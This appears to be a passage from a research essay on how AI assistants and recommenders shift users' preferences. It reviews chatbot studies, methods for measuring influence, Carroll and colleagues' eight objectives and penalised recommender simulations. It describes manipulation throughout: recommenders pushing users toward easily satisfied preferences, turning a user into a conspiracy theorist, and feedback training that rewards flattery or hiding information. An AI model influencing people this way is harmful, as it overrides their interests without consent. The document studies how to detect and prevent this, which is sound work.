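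*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines whom people want to talk to about emotional or personal matters. In two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a five-minute text conversation with a chatbot or a human stranger. In a longer trial, run with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Each person was randomly assigned to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

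| Trial | Exposure | When measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, experiments | One five-minute chat | Immediately | 70.1% preferred AI next time after talking to AI, 45.5% after talking to a stranger |
| Shi and colleagues, trial | Daily for 28 days | At the end | Preference for AI on personal matters rose 11.6 points with personal topics and fell 1.2 with impersonal ones |
| Kirk and colleagues, repeated | Weekdays for four weeks | At the end | Intention to seek AI companionship was 5.8 points higher (out of 100) with friend-like versions than with cold ones |
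| Kirk and colleagues, single | One conversation | A month later | A difference of 1.3 points, consistent with no effect |

Only the last of these results comes from people who had gone without the chatbot for a while, and it shows no clear effect. One conversation can evidently change a person's next choice, but a lasting change in what people want may take repeated conversations. Even with repetition, Shi and colleagues, and Kirk and colleagues in their four-week trial, measured preferences before the habit had time to fade. To call the change lasting, researchers would want to see it again after a month without the chatbot.

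Another weakness of the 28-day trial is that its groups differed at the start. Before it began, 31.6% of the people assigned personal topics already chose AI for personal matters, compared with 20.2% of those assigned impersonal ones. With about 330 people in each group, random assignment would rarely produce a gap that large. After adjustment for initial preferences, the odds of choosing AI at the end were still about three times as high with personal topics as with impersonal ones (95% interval 2.1 to 4.4). Participants could choose both AI and a human, and most still chose a human at the end, though that share fell from 82.1% to 76.5% overall.

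Some of these changes may be discoveries. In the short experiments, people who talked to the chatbot afterwards rated its emotional support higher than they had expected. They may have wanted supportive conversation all along and found a new source of it. Discovery is a less plausible explanation when people want something more while enjoying it less.

Kirk and colleagues found that in the first session, people rated friend-like versions of an AI 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but by the twentieth the advantage had shrunk to 4. Sadness at ending the conversations grew over the same sessions, and it grew more with the friend-like versions. For about 23% of participants, attachment rose while liking fell. An assistant would infer that these people's interest was fading if it tracked their ratings, but growing if it tracked their attachment. The researchers also found no benefit to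 emotional or social health from the friend-like versions.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) states its main finding in its title. It randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The group without a chatbot is useful because it shows how answers change when people just take the same survey twice. But that group had no task between surveys, so comparing it with the others doesn't separate the effect of talking to AI from the effect of thinking about one's problems 12 times. Comparisons between the three chatbot groups avoid this difficulty.

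### What the assistant's own records can't show

An assistant may be unable to tell whether it changed Ruth's taste, even with far more data on her than any trial collects. Suppose it served her dishes with a spiciness of 1 for 20 nights while her preferred spiciness rose from 0.3 to 0.75. The dinners may have changed her taste, or it may have risen the same way without them because a new flatmate cooks very hot lunches. The records would be the same either way. Another year of the same dinners wouldn't help, because the assistant would still have no record of how her taste changes when it serves something else.

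A good tracker hardly helps to show whether the dishes are changing Ruth's taste. It chooses dishes based on its estimate of what she likes, so the dishes and her taste change together whichever one is causing the other to change.

Data from many users have the same problem. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, researchers randomly assigned the topics, but participants decided how long to talk. According to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), those who talked longer were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. Long conversations may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have talked longer. Researchers can infer the effects of topics from this trial because topics were assigned at random, but they cannot infer the effects of conversation length.

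People who stop using an assistant also drop out of its records. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and tried to survey them again about a year later. Only 439 answered, and 108 of those no longer used chatbots. The company's own logs would have contained nothing about those 108 after they left. The analysis includes a statistical correction for dropouts, which depends on assumptions about the people who didn't reply.

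### Randomised dinners and time without the assistant

To measure its influence, the assistant would have to vary what it serves for reasons unrelated to Ruth's taste. Each night, it could toss a coin to decide whether to serve a dish with a heat of 0.5 or 0.1. If each dinner moves her taste 5% of the way toward the dish's heat, she would want food that is 0.02 hotter on average the day after the hotter dish than the day after the milder one. If the flatmate is responsible for the change in her taste, the coin toss would make no difference to what she wants.

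If Ruth's ratings have a noise of one point on a seven-point scale, or about 0.17 here, the assistant would need around 2,200 nights, or six years, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02. Longer blocks work much better because the influence accumulates. If her taste started from the same place, it would be 0.26 higher after 20 nights at 0.5 than after 20 nights at 0.1.

In practice, her preferences at the start of each block are where the previous block left them. If the assistant alternated between the two levels, this carry-over would reduce the difference to 0.19. The assistant would need about six blocks, or four months, to measure that difference if it averaged four ratings at the end of each block. It would still be choosing many of her dinners only for measurement, and drift from other causes would add more noise.

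Carry-over has also been a problem in real trials. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) switched people between an empathetic and an unempathetic exercise coach. Because the previous version might still affect how people saw the next one, the researchers also looked at how answers changed within each week rather than relying on raw averages alone. Long experiments with volunteers can end up small, and only 13 people completed this one.

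The variation should also separate features that usually occur together. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a provider who decides what a consumer tries while she is still discovering her tastes. If the options differ along only a few related dimensions, new experiences repeat the same information and she may never learn what she likes. If every spicy dish Ruth gets is also rich, neither she nor the assistant can tell which quality she enjoys. Serving some light spicy dishes and some rich mild ones would help both of them find out.

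A more direct way to estimate the inaction baseline is to observe people while they go without the assistant. *Constructive Alignment* describes a randomised study that could serve as a model, in which some people gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections. They followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Because they were chosen at random, the differences between them and the people who kept Facebook were an effect of having access to it.

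If Ruth took a break from the assistant after a year of use, it would reveal only the effects that fade. In the spice example, her taste stays at 0.75 when the assistant stops, so a month without it would show no change. Someone could easily conclude that the assistant had never influenced her, when its influence had lasted. A break cannot show who she would have become if she had never used the assistant.

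A delayed start can estimate the assistant's influence on preferences, though only as an average over many people. The provider could randomly choose half of its new users to start immediately and ask the other half to wait three months. Both groups would answer identically worded questions at the beginning and end of that period. If ratings vary between people with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, about 500 users in each group would be enough to detect an average influence of 0.3 points. The questions should come from outside the assistant, and some should concern choices it had no part in, such as what people order when they eat out alone.

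Even then, the people who wait may use a recipe site with its own recommendations or a rival assistant that pushes them in the same direction. The comparison would measure this assistant's effect relative to those alternatives, which is useful to someone choosing between them. But if all of them shifted people's tastes toward hotter food by the same amount, the measured influence of each would be zero.

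## Which of a person's changing preferences an assistant should serve

Even if an assistant tracked Ruth's preferences perfectly and knew exactly how far it had shifted them, it would still have to decide which to act on. Tracking methods assume that the current preference is always the right one. In the example by Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems, so she asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order her fast food.

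A change detector would correctly detect that Alice's preference has changed. But she foresaw the change and left instructions for it, so the change alone is not a reason to drop those instructions.

### Eight ways to choose between two Alices

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a DR-MDP, in which the assistant's actions can change the person's reward function. The objectives differ mainly in which version of that function is used to score the assistant's actions.

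Suppose Alice gives her instruction in January and asks for fast food in June. Even without an assistant, she would have wanted fast food by June, but she would have felt guilty about it. The assistant can soothe away her guilt so that she eats it contentedly.

| Objective | How it scores or chooses | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Scores each step by Alice's preferences at that step | Soothes her guilt and orders the food |
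| Final reward | Scores every step by her preferences at the end | Soothes her guilt, however she feels about that at first |
| Initial reward | Scores every step by her preferences at the start | Refuses, this year and every year after |
| Natural-shift reward | Scores each step by the preferences she would have had by then without the assistant | Orders the food if guilty Alice would want it on balance |
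| Constrained real-time reward | Uses real-time reward, but allows only policies that leave her preferences developing as they would have anyway | Orders the food only if that won't affect her later tastes, and never soothes her |
| Myopic reward | Scores only the next step, by her current preferences | Orders the food |
| Privileged reward | Scores every step by one set of preferences that the designer picked | Depends on which Alice the designer trusts |
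| ParetoUD | Requires all the preferences she could come to have to rate a policy at least as high as doing nothing, and picks one that no other such policy improves on | Does nothing |

If the assistant does nothing when Alice asks for a burger, it follows her January request not to order one. Even the most cautious rule in the table therefore favors her earlier preference over her current one.

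### Letting the later person judge

Real-time reward can favor changing a person's preferences, even though the person who lives through a moment seems the right one to judge it. Bob's recommender raised his later scores by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues also give a case in which maximizing real-time reward goes against the person's preferences both before and after the influence. Before any influence, the person values being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Afterwards, the values are 25 and 20. Both versions of the person would rather be left alone at every step, which scores 50 over ten steps. Influencing the person for nine steps and then stopping scores 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The assistant therefore influences the person although neither version wants it, because the influenced version gives both options higher scores.

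Final reward relies on hindsight, which could be wiser than judgments made along the way. Alice, for example, may realise only after a year that the diet did her good. But this objective ignores how bad the influence seems to the person at the time. Real-time reward counts the −100 that Bob assigns to his first conspiracy theory, so influencing him doesn't become the higher-reward choice until the third step. Under final reward, it does so after a single step, because only Bob's preferences after his conversion count.

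Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback. People compare replies after reading them, so a reply can score better by flattering the reader or hiding information.

### The reluctant poet

Under initial reward, everything is scored by Alice's January preferences, so the assistant gains nothing by changing how she scores outcomes, but it can gain by stopping her preferences from changing. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant arrived, it would keep him one and win him back if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months might not help, since the assistant would have kept his answer the same.

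Lock-in can also keep a person from discovering new things she enjoys. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a player at first enjoys only delivering plates of soup, but likes handling onions more each time she does it. Although putting an onion in the pot would help the team's score, a robot that serves her initial preferences would block her from picking one up, because she might come to enjoy a job that has no value under those preferences.

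Optimizing initial reward can also lead people to lose the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapted an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which someone who had always wanted to be a poet loses the desire. In their version, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he never gets round to it. His assistant could motivate him to become a poet, but he would then hate being one.

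Suppose each step is a year, and ambitious Derek values a year of poetry at 10 and a year in any other job at 0. Once he is a poet, he values each year of it at −10, the figure in the original example. Ten years as a poet score 100 by his initial preferences, but 10 − 9 × 10 = −80 by the preferences he holds at the time. An assistant that follows only his initial preferences would keep encouraging him for all ten years, even though he objects once he is a poet.

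Natural-shift reward should prevent lock-in because it evaluates the assistant by preferences that change as the person's would have changed without it. A tutor that starts with a child of eight would not still be serving an eight-year-old's tastes ten years later. This doesn't help Derek, because he would have stayed ambitious if left alone, so the assistant is still evaluated by his ambitious preferences. The objective also gives the assistant no credit for helping someone develop better preferences than they would have reached alone.

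An assistant that maximizes final reward makes Derek a poet until the last step and then lets him stop. His old ambition returns, and he looks back on the poetry with approval. Of the eight objectives, only real-time reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD reliably avoid influencing him.

### Ruling out influence, or ignoring the future

Constrained real-time reward lets the assistant satisfy a person's current preferences at every step, as long as it doesn't move them off the course they would have followed anyway. Very few actions meet this condition. If every dinner moves a person's taste 5% of the way towards the dish, for example, the assistant can't serve any dish that would alter that course. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues tried, the only policy that met the constraint was to do nothing.

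A myopic assistant scores only the next step, so it can't plan to change Alice in order to benefit later. But it still serves clickbait whenever that raises the immediate score, and it still pushes Derek into poetry.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016 YouTube chose videos one at a time, but it scored each by its predicted effect on watch time for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if such a system retrains repeatedly on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it approaches the policy that long-horizon planning would find.

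### Two people with the same numbers

Privileged reward works well if the designer knows which preferences deserve to count. Carroll and colleagues classify Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged-reward approach. It is defined as what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. An assistant cannot observe such a person, so it has to guess what they would want.

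The right choice also varies from case to case. Suppose Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. After a nudge she feels energetic and values nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Once energetic, she would even want the trainer to nudge her on days when she is tired and would object.

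These are the same numbers as in Bob's case. A rule that depends only on rewards and on how they change must therefore treat Bob and Diana alike, yet many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. The two cases differ in how the change comes about and what it does to the person, and the reward functions contain neither. Nora Ammann calls this the problem of legitimate value change, and Carroll and colleagues cite her on how hard it is to specify which influence is legitimate.

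A designer might avoid one mistake by trusting the preferences Diana has when she is energetic and the ones Bob had originally. But someone would still have to decide which preferences to trust for every hobby, diet and political opinion the assistant might affect. Even a sensible choice can do harm. For example, trusting Derek's ambitious preferences would make him miserable.

### A veto for every possible self

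ParetoUD tries to avoid picking a judge. A policy $\pi$ is "unambiguously desirable" if every set of preferences $\theta$ that the person could reach expects at least as much from it as from the inaction policy $\pi_0$:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_0) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

ParetoUD picks a Pareto efficient policy from among these, meaning that no other would be better for one set of preferences without being worse for another.

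The rule works for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. The rule therefore allows the assistant to encourage either career, even though doing so would change what Taylor wants.

The rule gives Diana no help. By tired Diana's standards, each nudge replaces a value of 10 with one of −100, so a plan with $k$ nudges scores $110k$ lower than doing nothing, and even a single nudge is vetoed. Energetic Diana would gain 200 from each nudge, but the rule never weighs one version's gain against another's loss. That is a strength, since the two sets of numbers may not be on the same scale, but it also means that one version's objection is always enough to block a plan.

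Many versions of a person get a veto because "reachable" includes any preference that some policy could bring about. A version of Bob who believes conspiracy theories can veto how the assistant treats Bob, even if only a manipulative assistant would ever create that version. The more persuasive an assistant is, the more versions of a person it could produce, and each can block a plan that all the others welcome.

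Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful. They still hope for acceptable compromises, since people manage to help one another without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Penalising departures from a baseline

A designer can also penalize unwanted influence and weigh that penalty against other goals. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

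Their method first learns from past interactions how users' preferences change, then uses this to predict how a new recommender would shift those preferences if it were deployed. It scores the items users would choose by the preferences the new recommender induces, by the users' initial preferences, and by their "natural" preferences, meaning those they would have developed under random recommendations. Training with the penalty maximises the equally weighted sum of the three scores.

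The simulated users shifted their preferences towards those they expected to be easiest to satisfy. The experimenters also made users more predictable when they held certain preferences, so a recommender could earn more by shifting users towards those preferences. One type of recommender optimized for only the next choice, and the other planned over a long horizon. In the first comparison, the experimenters had "oracle" access, meaning they knew the users' true preferences and how these changed. The table shows average totals over 1,000 simulated histories.

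| Recommender | By induced preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Next choice only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender scored best on the preferences it had induced and worst on the other two. It had pushed users into one narrow range of preferences, and before that change they would have found its choices worthless. With the penalty, the summed score rose from 6.33 to 16.05, while the score on induced preferences fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28.

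The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the sum, so the rise in the sum is unsurprising. The more useful result is that the penalty reduced engagement by nearly a third in the simulation, a loss that a company might not accept voluntarily.

Because nobody has oracle access to real people, the experimenters also trained recommenders on the learned model of the users. The penalty still raised the true sum, from 3.36 to 15.52. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, and its estimate for the penalised one, 15.15, was nearly right. But it estimated 7.17 for the unpenalised one, more than twice the true score. A company that relied on such a model would therefore have underestimated the harm from its worst option.

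Simulated users can't show whether real preferences change in this way, or how often a real recommender could benefit from changing them. The experimenters chose a setting in which manipulation would benefit the recommender. They also assumed they knew how preferences lead to choices, except in one test that used a mistaken assumption. The simulations also can't show whether people would mind having changed. By this measure, someone whose taste in music broadened would look much like someone whose taste narrowed, if both had moved equally far from the baseline.

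### Removing the reason to influence

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes rewarding an assistant for the effects of its actions, except those that come about by changing a "delicate" part of the world. A part of the world is delicate if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately steering it, as with a person's political beliefs.

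The designer forecasts how the person's preferences would develop under some default behaviour, then scores each possible action as if the preferences had developed that way. The forecast can come from simulating a trusted policy, applying a rule for how preferences usually change, or assuming that they stay as they are now.

Suppose an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short path as if the person were still standing there, which makes it worth nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, however, the agent takes the short path. Similarly, an assistant with this objective would gain nothing by soothing Alice into wanting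 burgers, but could still respond if she came to want them for other reasons. The assistant avoids being tied to January because it makes a new forecast for each decision.

An objective that removes a recommender's incentive to change users' preferences doesn't stop it from changing them. Farquhar and colleagues tested such an objective with ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever they saw. It slowed the drift in their preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes people safe only if their preferences are "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing them rarely do harm. Ruth turned towards hot food because of faulty recipe data, not because the system was trying to change her preferences, so this objective would not have protected her.

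The designer also needs a good forecast. Farquhar and colleagues note that beyond a single step, experiments alone can't isolate the effects that bypass the person's preferences, so the estimates depend on further assumptions. The method doesn't solve Derek's case either, because encouraging him to write still gets the highest score if the designer uses his forecast ambition to score the assistant.

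### What past and future selves can claim

Philosophers have mostly asked what the person should choose, which is easier in one respect because a person always decides at a particular moment. Under what Parfit called the present-aim theory, people should act on the aims they have now, so Alice is right to forbid fast food in January and right to order it in June. Under the self-interest theory, she should instead do what will be best for her in the long run, even against her present desires. An assistant that serves Alice at both times can't just adopt her present aim, because in June it has to decide whether her January instruction still binds it.

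In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone who would prefer being single if she married and would prefer being married if she stayed single. Bykvist argues that only how you feel about a life while you are leading it counts. She should therefore compare how she would feel about marriage as a wife with how she would feel about single life as a single woman.

Bykvist's rule gives the right answer for Derek, who would hate being a poet, but a worse one for Bob, who would be a contented conspiracy theorist. The rule is meant for someone choosing her own life, and it relies on each future self's judgment. That reliance is harder to justify when an assistant has shaped the future self. The principle is also disputed for well-being at a single time. In *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, Moreno (2025) argues against a constraint that Bykvist calls diagonalism.

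Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and takes a weighted average of what they value. Suppose Alice's June self values a burger at 8 and her January self values it at −10. The average favours ordering it only if her June self gets more than 10/18 of the weight, or about 56%. Setting the weights is the hard part, and Pettigrew devotes half the book to it.

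An assistant that learned these values from choices and averaged them could also give less weight to whichever self answered less carefully. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who picks salad over a burger 80% of the time has a reward gap of 1.4, and someone who picks the burger 60% of the time has a gap of 0.4. If the first were Alice in January and the second Alice in June, the assistant would have to weight her June preferences more than three times as heavily as her January ones before it chose the burger. Yet Alice's answers in June may be less consistent only because she is tired.

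Pettigrew also explains why a past self's preferences might deserve any weight. Blandine spent years practising music, and she studied hard at school so that she could support herself as a musician. Then she lost interest in music and won a place to study physics. Her schoolwork got her that place, but her past selves made their sacrifices for music. Pettigrew argues that a person who has fairly benefited from certain sacrifices by her past selves should give their preferences some weight. If months of dieting have improved Alice's health, January's Alice has this kind of claim on her.

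Sometimes Alice's request changes but her values do not. Pettigrew contrasts two people who call for a priest on their deathbeds. Bill, a lifelong atheist, does so out of fear. Brenda converted after seeing Michelangelo's *Pietà*, days before the accident that is killing her. Brenda's values have changed, so calling the priest is at least permissible. On Pettigrew's account, Bill still holds his atheist values but has stopped acting on them. If Alice is like Bill, her request for fast food is a lapse, and refusing it serves both her present values and those she held in January. If she is like Brenda, refusing it overrides her present values.

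### Teaching, therapy and the neutral baseline

All these proposals depend on some view of whether influence is bad in itself. A strict ban would rule out much of what people want from assistants. A language tutor tries to get its student to enjoy reading, and a therapy chatbot is meant to change how people think. Carroll and colleagues imagine a chatbot trained on the initial preferences of Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later. Some people also want their preferences to change. Pettigrew gives the example of Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he cared a little more for frivolity, and could come to do so by spending time with a witty friend.

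The case for a neutral baseline is that developers would otherwise decide which preferences users should have. A developer that steers users towards "better" preferences has to rank them, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that it may be unethical even to write down such a ranking for political views. Developers also earn money from some of the preferences they could encourage. A rule that keeps people's preferences close to what they would have been anyway doesn't require anyone to know which preferences are good.

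But someone still has to choose the baseline, which could be Alice's present tastes, her forecast tastes, her tastes after random recommendations or her tastes without any assistant. Each would allow the assistant to do different things. None is obviously neutral, and if a person already sees advertisements and feeds, her tastes are not developing free of outside influence even without the assistant.

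A workable compromise is to keep the baseline as the default and let the person waive it for a stated purpose. If Ruth asks for help in learning to like hot food, the assistant can serve her hot dishes. If she hasn't asked, it shouldn't shift her taste because hot dishes are easier to source. Giang could waive the baseline for frivolity without letting the assistant change his politics. The weakness is that an assistant could first influence what people ask for. A waiver is therefore more trustworthy if the person gives it before using the assistant for long, or repeats it after some time away.

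### Rules an assistant could follow

Before acting on a large change in Alice's preferences, the assistant could tell her what she asked for in January and ask whether she still wants it. Dey and colleagues found that people often preferred a check or a question when new evidence contradicted an old preference, and Li and colleagues found that models chose better replies when the user stated the change outright. Both results concern getting the current preference right, and they don't show that it should prevail over the earlier one.

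Confirmation is least reliable when the assistant may have caused the change. In later work on nudges, Pettigrew discusses judging a nudge by whether people approve of it afterwards, a test that can fail when the nudge has changed their values. A stricter test also requires their approval beforehand. An assistant could apply it by asking Ruth in January whether she would mind her taste in food shifting, then comparing her answer with what she says in June. It should use the same wording both times, since experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that changing the question can change the answer.

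**An assistant should honour commitments made in advance but leave a way out.** In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can sign a binding pledge to give 10% of his pension to charity, knowing that he will later want to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew relates the case to Parfit's Russian nobleman, who asks his wife to hold him to a promise that his older self may want to break. These are philosophical arguments that earlier selves can have a claim, and they don't provide experimental evidence that people are glad of the restraint. An assistant should be less rigid than Fernando's pension scheme, because Alice's doctor may tell her in May that she can eat what she likes.

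A delay would help separate a lapse from a real change. Suppose the assistant orders fast food only if Alice also asked for it the evening before. If she still values her diet but gives in to a craving on one evening in five, she would get about one fast-food meal a month instead of six. If she has really changed and asks on nine evenings in ten, she would get about 24 instead of 27. These figures assume that her cravings on different evenings are independent. If each craving lasted a week, she would need a longer delay. Alice should set the length herself in January, along with any exceptions.

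An assistant should let the person inspect and correct its record of their preferences. The best evidence for this comes from *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, in which a simulated household helper handled changed preferences much better when it received corrections than when it could only ask questions. Real people may correct less than the simulated ones did, since participants in the British study of AI writing assistance left most of the AI's paragraphs about their own opinions unchanged.

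Ruth might be just as quick to accept the assistant's summary of her tastes. The assistant would do better to ask for her own description first, then show her its record with the differences marked. The record should also keep dated entries of what she used to want and what the assistant was serving her at the time. If the record just replaces "likes mild food" with "likes hot food", she has no way to notice that the change began with the assistant's dinners.
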